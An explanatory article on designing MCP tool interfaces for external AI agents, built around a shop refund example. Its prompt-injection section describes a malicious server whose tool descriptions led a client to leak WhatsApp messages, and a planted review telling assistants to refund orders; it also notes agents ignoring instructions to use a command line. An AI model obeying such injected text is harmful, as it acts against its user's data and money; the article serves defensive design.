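# Tool and action interfaces for external AI agents: what is offered, what is guaranteed, and which internal layers stay hidden

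## What an agent sees, what it calls and what it gets back

Software services have long taken requests from other programs, often written by the service's own developers. AI agents are a newer kind of caller that combines a language model with the means to act. A travel assistant, for example, can find the nearest airport, look up visa rules and search for flights by sending requests to services and reading the replies. A service owner who wants to admit agents must decide which operations they may request, how to describe each one, and which parts of the system stay closed to them. These choices define a tool interface, or action interface, which consists of the operations, descriptions that a model can read, and the code that runs when a request arrives.

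An agent is external when the service owner controls neither its model nor its instructions. A shop that runs its own support chatbot picks the model, writes the instructions and can test the two together before customers use the chatbot. It can do none of this for a customer's personal assistant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that supplies the model's observations, permits or blocks its actions, stores its state and handles its failures. Someone else controls both parts of an external agent, so the shop cannot ensure that the harness checks a result before the assistant reports it to the customer, or that the instructions warn against requesting the same refund twice. It also may not learn which model the assistant uses.

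That leaves the owner with the text the interface presents and the rules the owner's code enforces on each call. The text may not match the rules. An advertised action is one the interface lists as available, whether or not a call to it would succeed. A guaranteed outcome is a result the service enforces or can prove.

### The Model Context Protocol

Such interfaces usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. Anthropic counts ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among the products that have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and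 Delimarsky (2026), reported in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, though downloads are a poor measure of how many services are in use.

The host is the application that runs the model, such as a chat program on a phone. The server is the program that a service owner runs to list tools and carry them out. A client is a part of the host that talks to exactly one server, so a host that uses five services runs five clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps consent, security policy and the full conversation history with the host, and specifies that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that a service owner sees a tool name, some arguments and perhaps a credential, and has to act without the conversation that led to the call.

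### One call, step by step

In a constructed example, a small online shop has sold a lamp for €80 as order 1042. The customer paid by card, and the lamp arrived broken. The customer tells a personal assistant to get the money back. The assistant runs on a host that the shop's developers have never seen, and the shop runs an MCP server.

The exchange starts when the host's client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a set of definitions, among them this one:

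```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund a paid order to the original payment method.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

(A single refund tool is only one way to offer this. The shop could also publish its existing routes, or let its refund page register functions through WebMCP, a draft browser interface.)

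The schema fixes the form of the inputs, which here are a required order number and an optional reason. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows a definition to include an output schema and annotations, which are machine-readable hints about behaviour. Hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Only the description and the annotations can cover what will be true of order 1042 after the call, so a caller can check that the reply has the right shape without learning what happened to the money.

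The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server change its list of tools over time and show different tools to callers with different credentials. Since July 2026, each list also includes a lifetime during which the client can treat its copy as fresh. The specification's example sets this at five minutes, so a host may offer its model a tool that the server withdrew four minutes ago.

Next the host puts the definitions in the text that the model reads, along with the customer's request, the host's own instructions and any tools from other servers. If two servers each offer a tool named `search`, the host has to tell them apart, for instance with a prefix. The model writes a tool name and arguments, here `refund_order` and the number 1042, but runs nothing itself; the host turns that output into a request.

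Before sending the request, the host may ask the customer to approve it. Under the specification, there should always be a person who can deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a strong recommendation rather than an obligation. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) overview, the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. The NSA found that some implementations have no way to codify approvals, and that a server the user has already approved can often change what it does without a new prompt. A call that reaches the shop is therefore weak evidence that a person agreed to it.

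The client now sends a `tools/call` request, and the shop's own code handles it. Servers must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize what they send back. A server can also stop partway through a call and ask for more input. On its developer blog, Google describes a tool that is about to delete three files. The server returns a question instead of a result, and the client puts the question to the user, then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The answer passes through the host, so the server has no direct evidence of who gave it.

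The server then returns a result containing text for the model, optionally some structured data, and a true-or-false flag, `isError`. If a call breaks a business rule, the flag is true and the text explains the problem, for example "Order 1042 is older than 30 days". The client should pass that text to the model so that it can correct itself. A malformed request, or a request for a tool that does not exist, instead produces a protocol error, which the model can seldom repair. After reading the result, the model either answers the customer or writes another call. Since July 2026 the protocol has kept no session between calls, so a server that needs to link them returns an identifier, such as a basket number, which the model has to copy into the next call.

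### Text that acts as an instruction

Everything in this cycle reaches the model as text, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection means placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The text can be in a web page, an email, a tool's result or a tool's description.

The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp message data without notice to the user. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one only after its second use, so a user who read the description carefully at installation would have found nothing wrong.

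Tool results are the other way malicious instructions can reach the model. Mohiuddin, in an Internet Engineering Task Force draft on MCP security, points to tools that return content from outside sources without cleaning it. The lamp shop could unintentionally run such a tool if it lets assistants fetch product reviews and somebody has written a review telling them to refund their user's latest order. If an assistant obeys, its refund call is well formed and carries the customer's valid credentials. The shop can't distinguish it from a call the customer wanted, because the conversation that would show the difference stays with the host.

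### What lies behind the tool

`refund_order` belongs to the outermost of several layers, the public interface, which consists of the tool list and whatever else outsiders may call. The business logic behind it is the code that applies the shop's rules, which allow refunds only within 30 days and never for more than the customer paid. This code calls internal routes, which read and change the database or send requests to outside companies such as the card processor.

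An internal route is an endpoint, query or function that developers wrote for the service's own components and not for outside callers. (An endpoint is an address at which a program takes requests.) A refund in this shop uses three of them:

- change order status, which moves order 1042 from "delivered" to "refunded";
- adjust payment, which instructs the card processor to return the €80;
- write to the ledger, which enters the refund in the shop's accounts.

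The shop's staff have a refund page that checks the order against the rules and then calls the three routes in that sequence. The routes repeat none of the checks, because their developers expected only the staff page to call them. The payment route can send a second €80, and the status route works whether or not any money has moved. This is reasonable as long as the staff page is the only caller, but it makes the routes poorly suited to external agents.

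Developers call a route "internal" because of the callers they had in mind, but an outsider may still be able to reach it. Mohiuddin describes tools that an adversarial prompt can direct to services that aren't exposed to the public internet, including some that listen only on their own machine.

### What a reply establishes

Suppose the server replies "Refund started for order 1042", with the error flag set to false. The assistant could now tell the customer three things. The first is that the shop lists a refund action, which was true when the client fetched the list. The second is that the shop accepted the call, which the reply supports. The third, which neither the list nor the reply establishes, is that the refund is complete: the order is marked as refunded, the €80 has gone back, and the ledger has a matching entry.

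A postcondition is a statement that must be true of the world once an action has succeeded. A refund has at least the three just given. An assistant that tells its user "you have your money back" is asserting one of them, and the reply alone is not enough evidence for that.

A gap between accepting a request and producing its result is normal in such systems, since slow work has to happen somewhere. Google gives the example of a refund tool. The server creates a task number, marks the task as "working", starts the refund in the background and returns at once. Google says such jobs take 10 to 60 seconds, and the client can check on the task until it finishes. The money may not have moved yet when the server replies. The example handles this well, because the reply text includes the status "working" and a number to follow up. But the result contains no error flag, so a harness that treats every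 reply without an error as success would report a finished refund.

Partial success is harder to express, because `isError` has only two values and neither describes it. In the lamp shop, the status route might run and the card processor then decline the refund, which leaves an order marked "refunded" and a customer without the €80. Or the refund might go through and the ledger entry fail, which leaves the accounts wrong. Whoever wrote the tool decides what the agent is told in these cases, and if the reply is lost, the agent learns nothing.

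The shop can describe more than it can guarantee. The description "Refund a paid order to the original payment method" does not by itself ensure that a refund will work that way. The shop's code, however, can refuse to refund more than €80 on order 1042, whatever an agent asks, and can provide the card processor's confirmation as proof of payment.

### Affordances

Long before language models, psychologists and designers had terms for the difference between what an object seems to allow and what it actually allows. An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers a particular user. The perceptual psychologist Gibson coined the noun in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but that height differs for a child and an adult, and the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a dog. An affordance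 is therefore a property of the surface and the animal together, and on Gibson's account it exists whether or not the animal notices it.

Norman, who brought the term "affordance" into design, wrote in *Affordances and Design* that he should have said "perceived affordance", because a designer cares more about what the user perceives than about what is true. A user can click anywhere on a screen, he observes, but most clicks do nothing, so the useful question is whether the user perceives that a click in a certain place would do something. Similarly, an agent can put any name into a `tools/call` request, but the tool list makes some names look worth trying. For external agents, though, perception should not take priority over what is true. A person who clicks a dead button sees that nothing happened, whereas an agent may pass its mistaken belief on to a customer who never saw the interface.

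Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, keeps both sides in view by separating an affordance from the information about it. A vertical door handle suggests pulling, and the door may be locked. His scheme has four cells, and they fit tools closely:

| Gaver's term | In a tool interface | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Offered and working | `refund_order` is on the list and refunds go through |
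| Hidden affordance | Working but not offered | The payment route is on no list, yet it responds to anyone who finds its address |
| False affordance | Offered but not working | `refund_order` is on the list, but the shop's contract with the card processor has lapsed |
| Correct rejection | Neither offered nor working | No tool changes a stranger's order, and the server refuses attempts |

Gaver treats hidden affordances as a source of mistakes because people overlook actions they could have taken. But a service owner often wants affordances hidden. Norman allows for this, noting that designers sometimes leave "back doors" for maintenance staff that ordinary users should not know about.

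Gaver also describes sequential affordances, where acting on one possibility reveals the next. For example, a person has to grasp a door handle before they can feel that it turns. The same pattern occurs when an MCP server returns a basket number that the model needs to add an item.

The four cells treat a tool as either working or not, but a tool can work for one order and fail for the next, or complete two steps of three. It can also act differently from its description, for example by paying the €80 as store credit. The scheme sorts actions well enough, but judging a single call means asking separately whether it was accepted and what it did.

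Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) argued that many uses of "affordance" in interface research are incompatible with Gibson's concept, and that his concept has limited relevance there anyway. The objection has some force here, because Gibson meant direct perception, without inference, and a model that reads a tool description is interpreting words. Gaver's classification of affordances carries over to software better than Gibson's account of perception does. Learning may not carry over either. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) describes users who misjudge an affordance and correct themselves through feedback over time, but an external agent may start its next session with no record of a failed call unless its host keeps one.

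Gibson's point that an affordance depends on the user does apply to software agents. *Signifiers as a First-class Abstraction in Hypermedia Multi-Agent Systems* (Vachtsevanou, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) applies it to agents on the web. It defines a signifier, a cue that reveals an affordance, as a combination of a behaviour specification, the abilities an agent should have, the context that should hold, and a measure of relevance. In its example, the cue for closing a robotic arm's gripper recommends that the agent be able to log in as an operator and that the gripper be open. Designers write these cues for types of agent because they typically do not know which individual agents will use them. An MCP server does a little of this when it fits its tool list to the caller's credentials. The lamp shop's server, for example, shows `refund_order` only to callers with permission to request refunds.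 The abilities and context in a signifier are recommendations and do not constrain what an agent tries. Similarly, a caller without permission can still send the name `refund_order`, so the server has to check the credential again when the call arrives.

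## The case for exposing existing routes, commands and code

Many services already publish an API (application programming interface), a documented set of endpoints that outside developers can call. Some also offer a command-line program that does the same work from typed commands. The simplest way to give agents access is to let them use these interfaces as they are.

Suppose that other companies' programs have been requesting refunds through the lamp shop's public API for years. The endpoint handles cases that the designer of a new tool might forget, such as an order paid partly by gift card, and the shop's developers have fixed the bugs that earlier callers ran into. If agents use the same endpoint, the shop has one contract to maintain and can change its refund rules in one place. An agent can also combine small operations to meet requests that nobody at the shop planned for. For example,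 if it can list orders, look up products and compare dates, it can tell a customer which of their lamps are still under warranty without a special tool.

The number of operations was the deciding factor for Cloudflare, which sells network and security services for websites. The company first built separate MCP servers for individual products, each with a fixed set of tools. But its API has over 2,500 endpoints, and Carey concluded in *Code Mode* that no collection of hand-maintained servers could keep up.

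### From an endpoint to a tool

Many APIs come with an OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of each endpoint. Companies already generate client libraries from such files, and jamiedubs, in *LLM plugins and the state of MCP*, expects them to generate MCP servers in the same way. This constructed entry describes the shop's public refund endpoint:

```yaml
/orders/{order_id}/refunds:
  post:
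    operationId: createRefund
    summary: Refund a paid order
    parameters:
      - name: order_id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: { type: string }
      - name: Idempotency-Key
        in: header
        schema: { type: string }
    requestBody:
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            properties:
              reason: { type: string, enum: [damaged, late, unwanted] }
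    responses:
      "202": { description: Refund accepted but not yet paid }
      "409": { description: Order already refunded }
```

Generators differ in detail, but a typical translation goes like this:

| OpenAPI field | In the generated tool |
|---|---|
| `operationId` | The tool's name, `createRefund` |
| `summary` | The tool's description |
| `order_id` in the path | A required input |
| `reason` in the body | An optional input with the same three permitted values |
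| `post` and the path | Hidden from the model; the wrapper uses them to build the request |
| `Idempotency-Key` header | An ordinary optional input, or nothing |
| The 202 and 409 responses | No field of their own |

Turning an existing route into an MCP tool preserves the inputs well but loses the meaning of the replies, because an MCP tool definition has nowhere to list what each status code stands for. For example, code 202 means that the shop has not yet paid, but a wrapper that treats every code in the 200s as success drops that warning.

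Losing the header is a subtler problem. The shop uses the key in the header to recognize a repeated request and avoid paying again. This makes the refund idempotent, meaning that performing it several times with the same arguments has the same effect as performing it once. If the generator drops the header, an agent that never received a reply cannot safely retry. If the generator turns the header into an ordinary input, the model has to make up a key, and a new key on the second attempt could cause a second refund.

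An OpenAPI file also mostly describes operations one at a time, while the tutorial that explains their order is a separate document. Nordic APIs' *Why MCP Shouldn't Wrap an API One-to-One* gives the example of creating a user, which may also involve assigning permissions, updating labels and sending a welcome email. A one-to-one wrapper leaves the agent to work out that sequence. The tools are easy to regenerate after an API change, but somebody still has to check that the descriptions are clear enough for a model to use, which weakens the claim that there is only one contract to maintain.

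Tool definitions for a large API can also exceed a model's context window, which is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can take in at once. Carey calculates that ordinary tool definitions for the whole Cloudflare API would fill 1.17 million tokens, more than the leading models could hold. Even a long list that fits may make it harder for a model to pick the right tool.

For these reasons, few people still defend plain wrappers. Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) advises against them, and Tiwari's *Is MCP Dead?* (2026) reports that the consultancy Thoughtworks put naive API conversion in the "Hold" ring of its technology guide. The arguments for reusing existing commands and code are better.

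### Commands with help on demand

A coding agent usually has a shell, a text interface for running programs on a computer. It can run a program with `--help`, read the list of subcommands, and then ask for help on the relevant one, so it doesn't need every command's definition in advance.

It can also cut down the output before the model sees it. *MCPはなぜ復権したのか* (Hiraoku, 2026), a Japanese account of MCP's comeback, uses an invented customer-support program as an example. One command fetches the open tickets and passes them to `jq`, a small filtering program, which keeps only the number, title and assignee of each high-priority ticket. The model reads only those lines. If something goes wrong, a person can run the same command to investigate.

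Zechner (2025), a developer, argued that GitHub's MCP server reimplements what GitHub's command-line program does, and that agents usually get much better results by running the program. In *What if you don't need MCP at all?* (2025), he added that popular servers have to cover every use, so they carry many tools with long descriptions.

GitHub's program is a favourable case, though, because models have probably seen many examples of it in training, whereas they will have seen none of a company's own new program. chrlschn (2026), in *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!*, points out that agents using custom programs have the same context problem as with MCP and also lose MCP's structure.

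In *CLI-Anything* (CLI stands for command-line interface), Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) extend the approach to applications that people normally operate with a mouse. Their wrapper for Blender, a 3D graphics program, has 53 public commands. Each command that edits the scene changes a text description of it, and the agent can inspect the description and undo changes. To produce an image, the wrapper turns the description into a script, runs the real Blender without a window, and checks that the image file exists. It checks because Yang, Fan and Huang saw programs exit without an error but produce nothing useful across several applications.

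Their evaluation consists mostly of counts. The catalogue holds 65 of the project's own wrappers and 18 third-party programs, and agents make 87.8% of the calls to it. The evaluation also includes recorded demonstrations, but it doesn't compare how often agents finish a task through commands and through the screen, so the claim that they do better with commands still rests on argument.

### Code that calls many operations

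An agent without a general shell can get similar freedom by writing code that calls tools. Ronacher (2025) proposed an MCP server with a single tool that accepts program code in *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*. *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai), an earlier Cloudflare post with the same title as Carey's, described a version that works with any MCP server.

In their version, the host fetches the tool definitions and converts them into TypeScript functions. The model gets those functions and one real tool, which runs the code the model writes. The code runs in a sandbox that has no internet access and can reach only the connected MCP servers. Each function call goes to the agent's supervising program, which adds the access token and forwards the request. Only the code's printed output returns to the model.

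Anthropic illustrated the benefit with a task that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a Salesforce customer record. With direct calls, the model reads the transcript in the result of one call and then writes it out as an argument to the next. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make copying mistakes. If code makes the calls instead, it passes the transcript from one function to the other without the model reading it.

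Varda and Pai think models do better this way because they were trained on code from millions of open-source projects but only on contrived examples of tool calls. That's plausible, but their post includes no experiment that tests it. Converting a tool to code also can't supply details missing from its definition. In their sample, all four functions return a type that permits any fields, so the model has to guess the field names or print a result to see them.

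The token savings vary widely. Anthropic's figure of 150,000 tokens cut to 2,000 comes from a worked example, not a measurement. In a test by the analyst firm AIMultiple, code execution used 165,000 input tokens, compared with 771,000 for ordinary MCP, but 2.2 times as many output tokens, which typically cost more each. In Anthropic's later tests, processing tool results in code reduced token use by about 37% on complex tasks. The savings presumably depend on how much intermediate data a task produces.

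Varda and Pai's version requires the host to supply the sandbox, which is awkward for a service owner. Carey's server removes this requirement by running the code on Cloudflare's side. It offers two tools, `search` and `execute`, whose definitions take about 1,000 tokens however large the API grows. In Carey's example, a user asks for protection against an attack that floods a website with traffic. The agent writes code that filters the OpenAPI file and gets back ten firewall endpoints. It then looks up the permitted values of one field, lists the site's existing rules and fetches the two relevant sets, making four tool calls in total. These calls only read data, and the example ends before the agent changes a setting, the step at which a mistake would start to matter.

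Anthropic warns that running code written by an agent requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid. Cloudflare's sandbox has no file system and blocks outside connections by default, and the agent gets only the permissions the user selected when connecting. Varda and Pai say that the code never sees the access keys and so cannot leak them. The code can still misuse whatever the keys permit, for example by requesting ten refunds in a loop. Human approval is also harder, because a host can show a customer an order number when asking them to approve `refund_order`, but for `execute` it would show a script.

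### Command lines versus MCP in 2026

The success of coding agents that use shells led some developers to conclude that MCP was unnecessary. In January 2026 Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, wrote that "mcp were a mistake. bash is better" (Bash is a common shell), as Hall reports in *MCP Isn't Dead. We're Just Early*. On 28 February a post by Eric Holmes, "MCP is dead. Long live the CLI", reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News. According to the blogger kfchou, Holmes argued that models are already expert at established command-line tools, and complained that he had to restart his coding agent because an MCP server had failed to start. kfchou also reports that in March Denis Yarats, co-founder of the AI search company Perplexity, announced that the company was moving away from MCP internally in favour of APIs and command lines.

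Hiraoku sorts the complaints by who could fix them. Hosts caused much of the context problem by loading every tool definition at the start. Tool designers added to it by building tools that returned large results with no way to filter them. The opening handshake and the session records, which made large services harder to run, came from the protocol itself.

Hosts responded with tool search, which loads a definition only when the model searches for it. Anthropic reports that this typically cuts the tokens used for definitions by more than 85%. Ronacher (2025) noted that in an early version, the full set of possible tools still could not change once a conversation began, and the search only matched text patterns.

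Before the July 2026 specification, the protocol required a service with many machines to keep sending each caller to the same machine or to share session records among its machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Now any machine can answer any request. Tool lists also arrive in a fixed order, which helps hosts reuse text that the model has already processed.

Some critics then changed their minds. In *Code execution with MCP*, Willison (2025) said he no longer used MCP with coding agents because command-line programs and code libraries worked better. On 31 July 2026, three days after the new specification came out, he wrote that he was warming to MCP again. His reasons included the risk of giving an agent a shell, easier auditing, smaller models and the simpler specification. Hiraoku discusses a post on X whose writer now preferred MCP for many integrations, to their own surprise, citing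 better tool calling by models, on-demand loading and the end of sessions. In *I was wrong about MCPs*, Gospodarczyk (2026) came to favour servers that let an agent search for capabilities and execute them, though he still thinks single-service servers and command lines work well for many uses. These accounts report the preferences of experienced users and do not include measurements of how often agents complete their tasks.

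Despite their slogans, the two camps agree on some of the conditions that favor a command line. Tiwari recommends one when the agent has a shell, a good program already exists, and the user is a developer on their own machine. Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, recommends command lines for personal agents on a computer where the user has already signed in to each service. Sonawane (2026), in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, compares MCP and command lines on 14 points and prefers command lines for local work by one user, and MCP where a service needs fine-grained access control, separated credentials and audit records.

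The most durable argument for MCP may be that it handles sign-in. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Sean Lynch said the protocol's value lies in keeping authentication out of the text that the model reads. He suggested that an ideal MCP might be only a sign-in gateway to the existing API.

Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, explains in *MCP or CLI?* why it offers both an MCP server and a command-line program. With the command-line program, an agent can save a long log of user activity as files and search it piece by piece, which would be inefficient to reproduce on an MCP server. But an agent does not know by default that the program exists, whereas its host shows it MCP tools directly. This difference can lead agents to ignore instructions. In *When MCP is present, it always wins*, Sandoval (2026) found that agents with access to the MCP server of CircleCI, a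 software-testing service, used it even when told to use the command line.

The lamp shop meets none of Tiwari's conditions. Its customers' assistants may run on phones without a shell, and few people would install a program to return a lamp. The shop could still offer code execution on its own server if it had enough operations to justify the sandbox.

### Public APIs and internal routes

Most of these proposals open interfaces that outsiders could already use. Cloudflare's server covers a documented API, and GitHub's program acts through the user's own account. Yang and colleagues come closest to exposing internals, with a wrapper for the card game Slay the Spire II. The wrapper runs code inside the game, reads private fields and presses internal buttons, but it gives agents only 24 actions, such as playing a card or choosing a route on the map. The designers deliberately made these actions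 less expressive than the game's internals. The game also runs on the player's own computer, so a bad call doesn't damage anyone else's data.

The lamp shop's three internal routes have none of the advantages that make its public API worth reusing. The shop never documented them for outsiders, has tested them only with calls from the staff page, and may change them without notice. Nordic APIs recommends keeping sensitive systems private and giving agents a separate layer. Letting an agent combine small operations is also dangerous with these routes, because they skip the shop's checks. The public refund endpoint, by contrast, applies the 30-day limit and the €80 ceiling on every call, so those rules hold in any program the agent writes that uses it.

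## The case for a small set of task-level actions

The lamp shop's public refund endpoint enforces the shop's rules, but it does little to help an agent decide which calls to make. A task-level action completes a user's task in one call by running several internal routes. Advocates want a service to offer a few such actions, each close to something a user would ask for, and to hide the internal routes. One of their arguments is that models make mistakes in long sequences of calls. The other predates AI agents by about fifty years and applies to any program that calls another.

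### Hiding what is likely to change

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for the same small program. The program took lines of text, repeatedly moved the first word of each line to the end to produce every rotation, and printed all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design followed the flowchart, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing that all worked on shared tables in memory. The other design hid a design decision inside each module. Only one module contained the details of how lines were stored, and the rest called functions to get, say, the third character of a word.

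Parnas then listed decisions that the programmers might later reverse. If they stopped keeping all the lines in memory, they would have to change every module in the flowchart design, but only the storage module in the other design. He called his criterion information hiding. Each module hides a design decision from the others, and its interface reveals as little as possible about how the module works.

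Parnas also found a mistake in his preferred design. It specified the order of the rotations, which callers didn't need to know, and so ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. He recommended keeping the order of processing inside a single module, as far as practical. Three separate refund routes would go against that recommendation, because every caller would have to know the order in which to use them.

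Callers also come to depend on details that nobody meant to expose. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's law: once an API has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour, whatever the documentation promises. Their example is the hash table, a data structure that returns its items in no obvious order. Programmers write code that relies on the order anyway, so some languages shuffle it to discourage them. Some programs now use the shuffling as a source of random numbers and would break if it were removed. Google's engineers think planning can reduce the effect but never eliminate it.

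Hiding a route limits what callers can observe, and therefore what they can depend on. If outsiders could call the shop's status route, some warehouse program would eventually use the change to "refunded" as a signal that a parcel is coming. The shop could then no longer move that step without breaking the program.

### When the caller rereads the interface

Both arguments assume a developer who reads the documentation, writes code and moves on. Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* that an agent works from the description each time it plans a step. Steve Krouse, a developer quoted by Willison (2025), concluded that the owner of an MCP server can change its definitions constantly, because a model reads them afresh every time and the owner hasn't promised to keep them stable. The owner of an ordinary API has made that promise,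 and breaking it means somebody has to urgently fix the code that relies on the API.

Krouse has a point about structure. If the shop renames the input `reason` to `cause`, a model that reads the new schema will fill in the new field, while a fixed program will fail. But hosts don't always show models the latest schema. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes a directory for ChatGPT and Codex that scans each published server daily. If the automated checks flag a change to a tool, the directory keeps using the approved definition. OpenAI therefore tells owners to keep their servers compatible with the approved schemas until the new ones go live.

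API Evangelist's *How do I version an MCP server without breaking agents?* treats a tool's name and description as the contract, because the model uses them to decide when to call the tool. Rewriting the description can change what every connected agent does without changing the schema, so automated checks for breaking changes miss it. Of the 61,097 MCP tools API Evangelist had catalogued, 58,937 had a prose description. The site advises owners never to reuse a tool's name for different behaviour, and to give any tool they retire an end date and a named successor.

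Hyrum's law still applies, but agents depend more on the wording of tool descriptions and less on field names. One refund description is easier to keep stable than three, and the shop can rebuild the routes behind it without changing the text the model reads.

### Redesigning the refund

Suppose the shop exposed its three internal routes as tools. An assistant that wanted the €80 back for order 1042 would have to fetch the order and look up the refund rules. It would then call the three routes in turn, which makes five calls in all. The shop can offer one action instead:

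```json
{
  "name": "request_refund",
  "description": "Request a full refund for one of the signed-in customer's orders. Use this when the customer wants money back, not a replacement. Repeating the call for the same order does not pay twice.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "late", "unwanted"]
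      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

When a call arrives, the shop's code does the following:

1. It identifies the customer from the credential and checks that order 1042 is theirs.
2. It looks for an existing refund on the order and, if it finds one, returns that refund's details and stops.
3. It checks that the customer has paid and that the 30 days have not run out.
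4. It fills in the amount, €80, and the destination, the original card.
5. It creates a refund record, of which the database allows only one per order, sets the order to "refund pending" and adds a provisional ledger entry.
6. It instructs the card processor to return the money, with a key that lets the processor recognize a repeat.
7. When the processor confirms, it marks the order "refunded" and makes the ledger entry final.

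The staff page marks an order "refunded" before any money has moved. The new sequence puts the steps the shop can reverse before the payment, which it cannot easily reverse. If the processor declines the payment, the code deletes the refund record and the provisional entry and sets the order back to "delivered". If step 7 fails, the customer already has the €80, so the code must keep retrying that step instead of undoing the earlier ones. If the processor never responds, the code must find out whether the payment went through before it undoes the earlier steps or tries step 7.

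| Question | Three exposed routes | `request_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order eligible? | The agent judges, if it has found the rules | The shop's code checks |
| How much should the shop refund? | The agent supplies an amount | The code reads €80 from the order |
| Which step comes first? | The agent infers it from three descriptions | The code follows one sequence |
| What if the processor declines? | The agent has to notice and restore the order's status | The code restores it |

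The shop's developers can test their code against each of these failures before any customer uses it. With three routes, every customer's assistant, running on a model the shop did not choose, would have to work out the same recovery logic from the tool descriptions.

### The arithmetic of chained calls

If each of the five calls succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, compared with 95% for a single call of the same reliability. If the agent stops at the first failure and a failed call changes nothing, about 14% of attempts end before the shop's records change. Another 8% end after the status has changed but before the payment and the ledger entry are both complete.

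Calls within one conversation are seldom independent, though. If the shop's server is down, or the assistant has misunderstood the customer, several calls fail for the same reason. Failures can then bunch together in a few conversations, even if each call succeeds 95% of the time overall. All five calls succeed in 95% of conversations if the five calls always fail together, and in 75% (1 − 5 × 0.05) if no two failures fall in the same conversation. The 77% is therefore close to the worst case.

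The 95% average may not hold over a chain, however. It might come from tests of single calls with correct inputs, whereas in a real chain a wrong order number from the first call spoils everything after it. Cronofy, which sells scheduling software, argues that every extra step gives the agent another chance to make a bad assumption or rely on stale information. If so, the fifth call is less reliable than the first even when the first four went well, and the chain's success rate falls below 77%. But an agent that notices and repairs half of its failures raises the success rate of each step to 97.5% and of the whole chain to about 88%.

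*The Tool Abstraction Problem*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, cites a bleaker figure from Sam Partee, head of engineering at the tool company Arcade.dev. He says multiple benchmarks show failure rates above 50% for six or more calls in sequence, but the article doesn't name them. If failures are independent, his figure means each call in a six-call sequence succeeds less than 89% of the time. At 95% per call, all six would succeed about 74% of the time.

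Bundling the calls prevents only the failures that the model causes. A card processor that declines one refund in twenty will do so whether a model or the shop's code sends the request, though the code can clean up the same way each time.

### How much to put in one action

SpecterOps, a security company, started from the opposite design. Its product BloodHound, which maps the paths an attacker could take through an organization's systems, already had a mature API. Pomeroy (2026), in *Designing an MCP Server for AI Agents*, recounts that exposing the endpoints with good descriptions seemed mechanical. But as his team watched an agent use the tools, they kept asking which tool it should use, rather than which ones it could. Many endpoints existed for historical reasons, such as speeding up one screen or supporting an old workflow, that were irrelevant to an agent investigating a security finding.

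The team cut the server down to a couple of simple calls, which worked well across several test datasets for the one task they had chosen. Then they added tools wherever the agent struggled. For example, an agent that found an attack path could probably build a link to show it to the user in BloodHound by learning how the product encodes its web addresses, but the team gave it a tool that returns the link. Pomeroy's general rule is that an interface is missing something if an agent has to leave it and reconstruct knowledge of the product. He explains his reasoning but gives no success rates for the versions before and after, so the size of the gain is unclear.

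*General Best Practices*, from the customer-management software company Salesforce, warns against making tools too granular or too coarse. Tools are too granular if an agent must call them in a set order to get a useful result, which often happens when a team maps its internal API directly to tools. A tool is too coarse if it bundles steps that an agent might need to separate, as in Salesforce's example of a single call that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson. The agent cannot step in after the scoring or reuse one step elsewhere. Salesforce's test is whether a call produces a useful result on its own. When in doubt, it recommends starting with coarser tools and splitting them later.

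`request_refund` passes this test because an agent has no useful decision to make between the payment and the ledger entry. An action that refunded the lamp and ordered a new one would fail it, because some customers want only the money.

Cronofy offers separate tools for reading and updating calendar events rather than one tool per workflow, and agents reliably combine them to move a meeting. The update tool is still narrower than the corresponding API endpoint, which can change anything about an event. The author has a hunch that more than two steps in a row would cause new kinds of failure, and adds that older or cheaper models may need even two steps combined into one. A service owner who doesn't know which model is calling has reason to design for the weaker ones.

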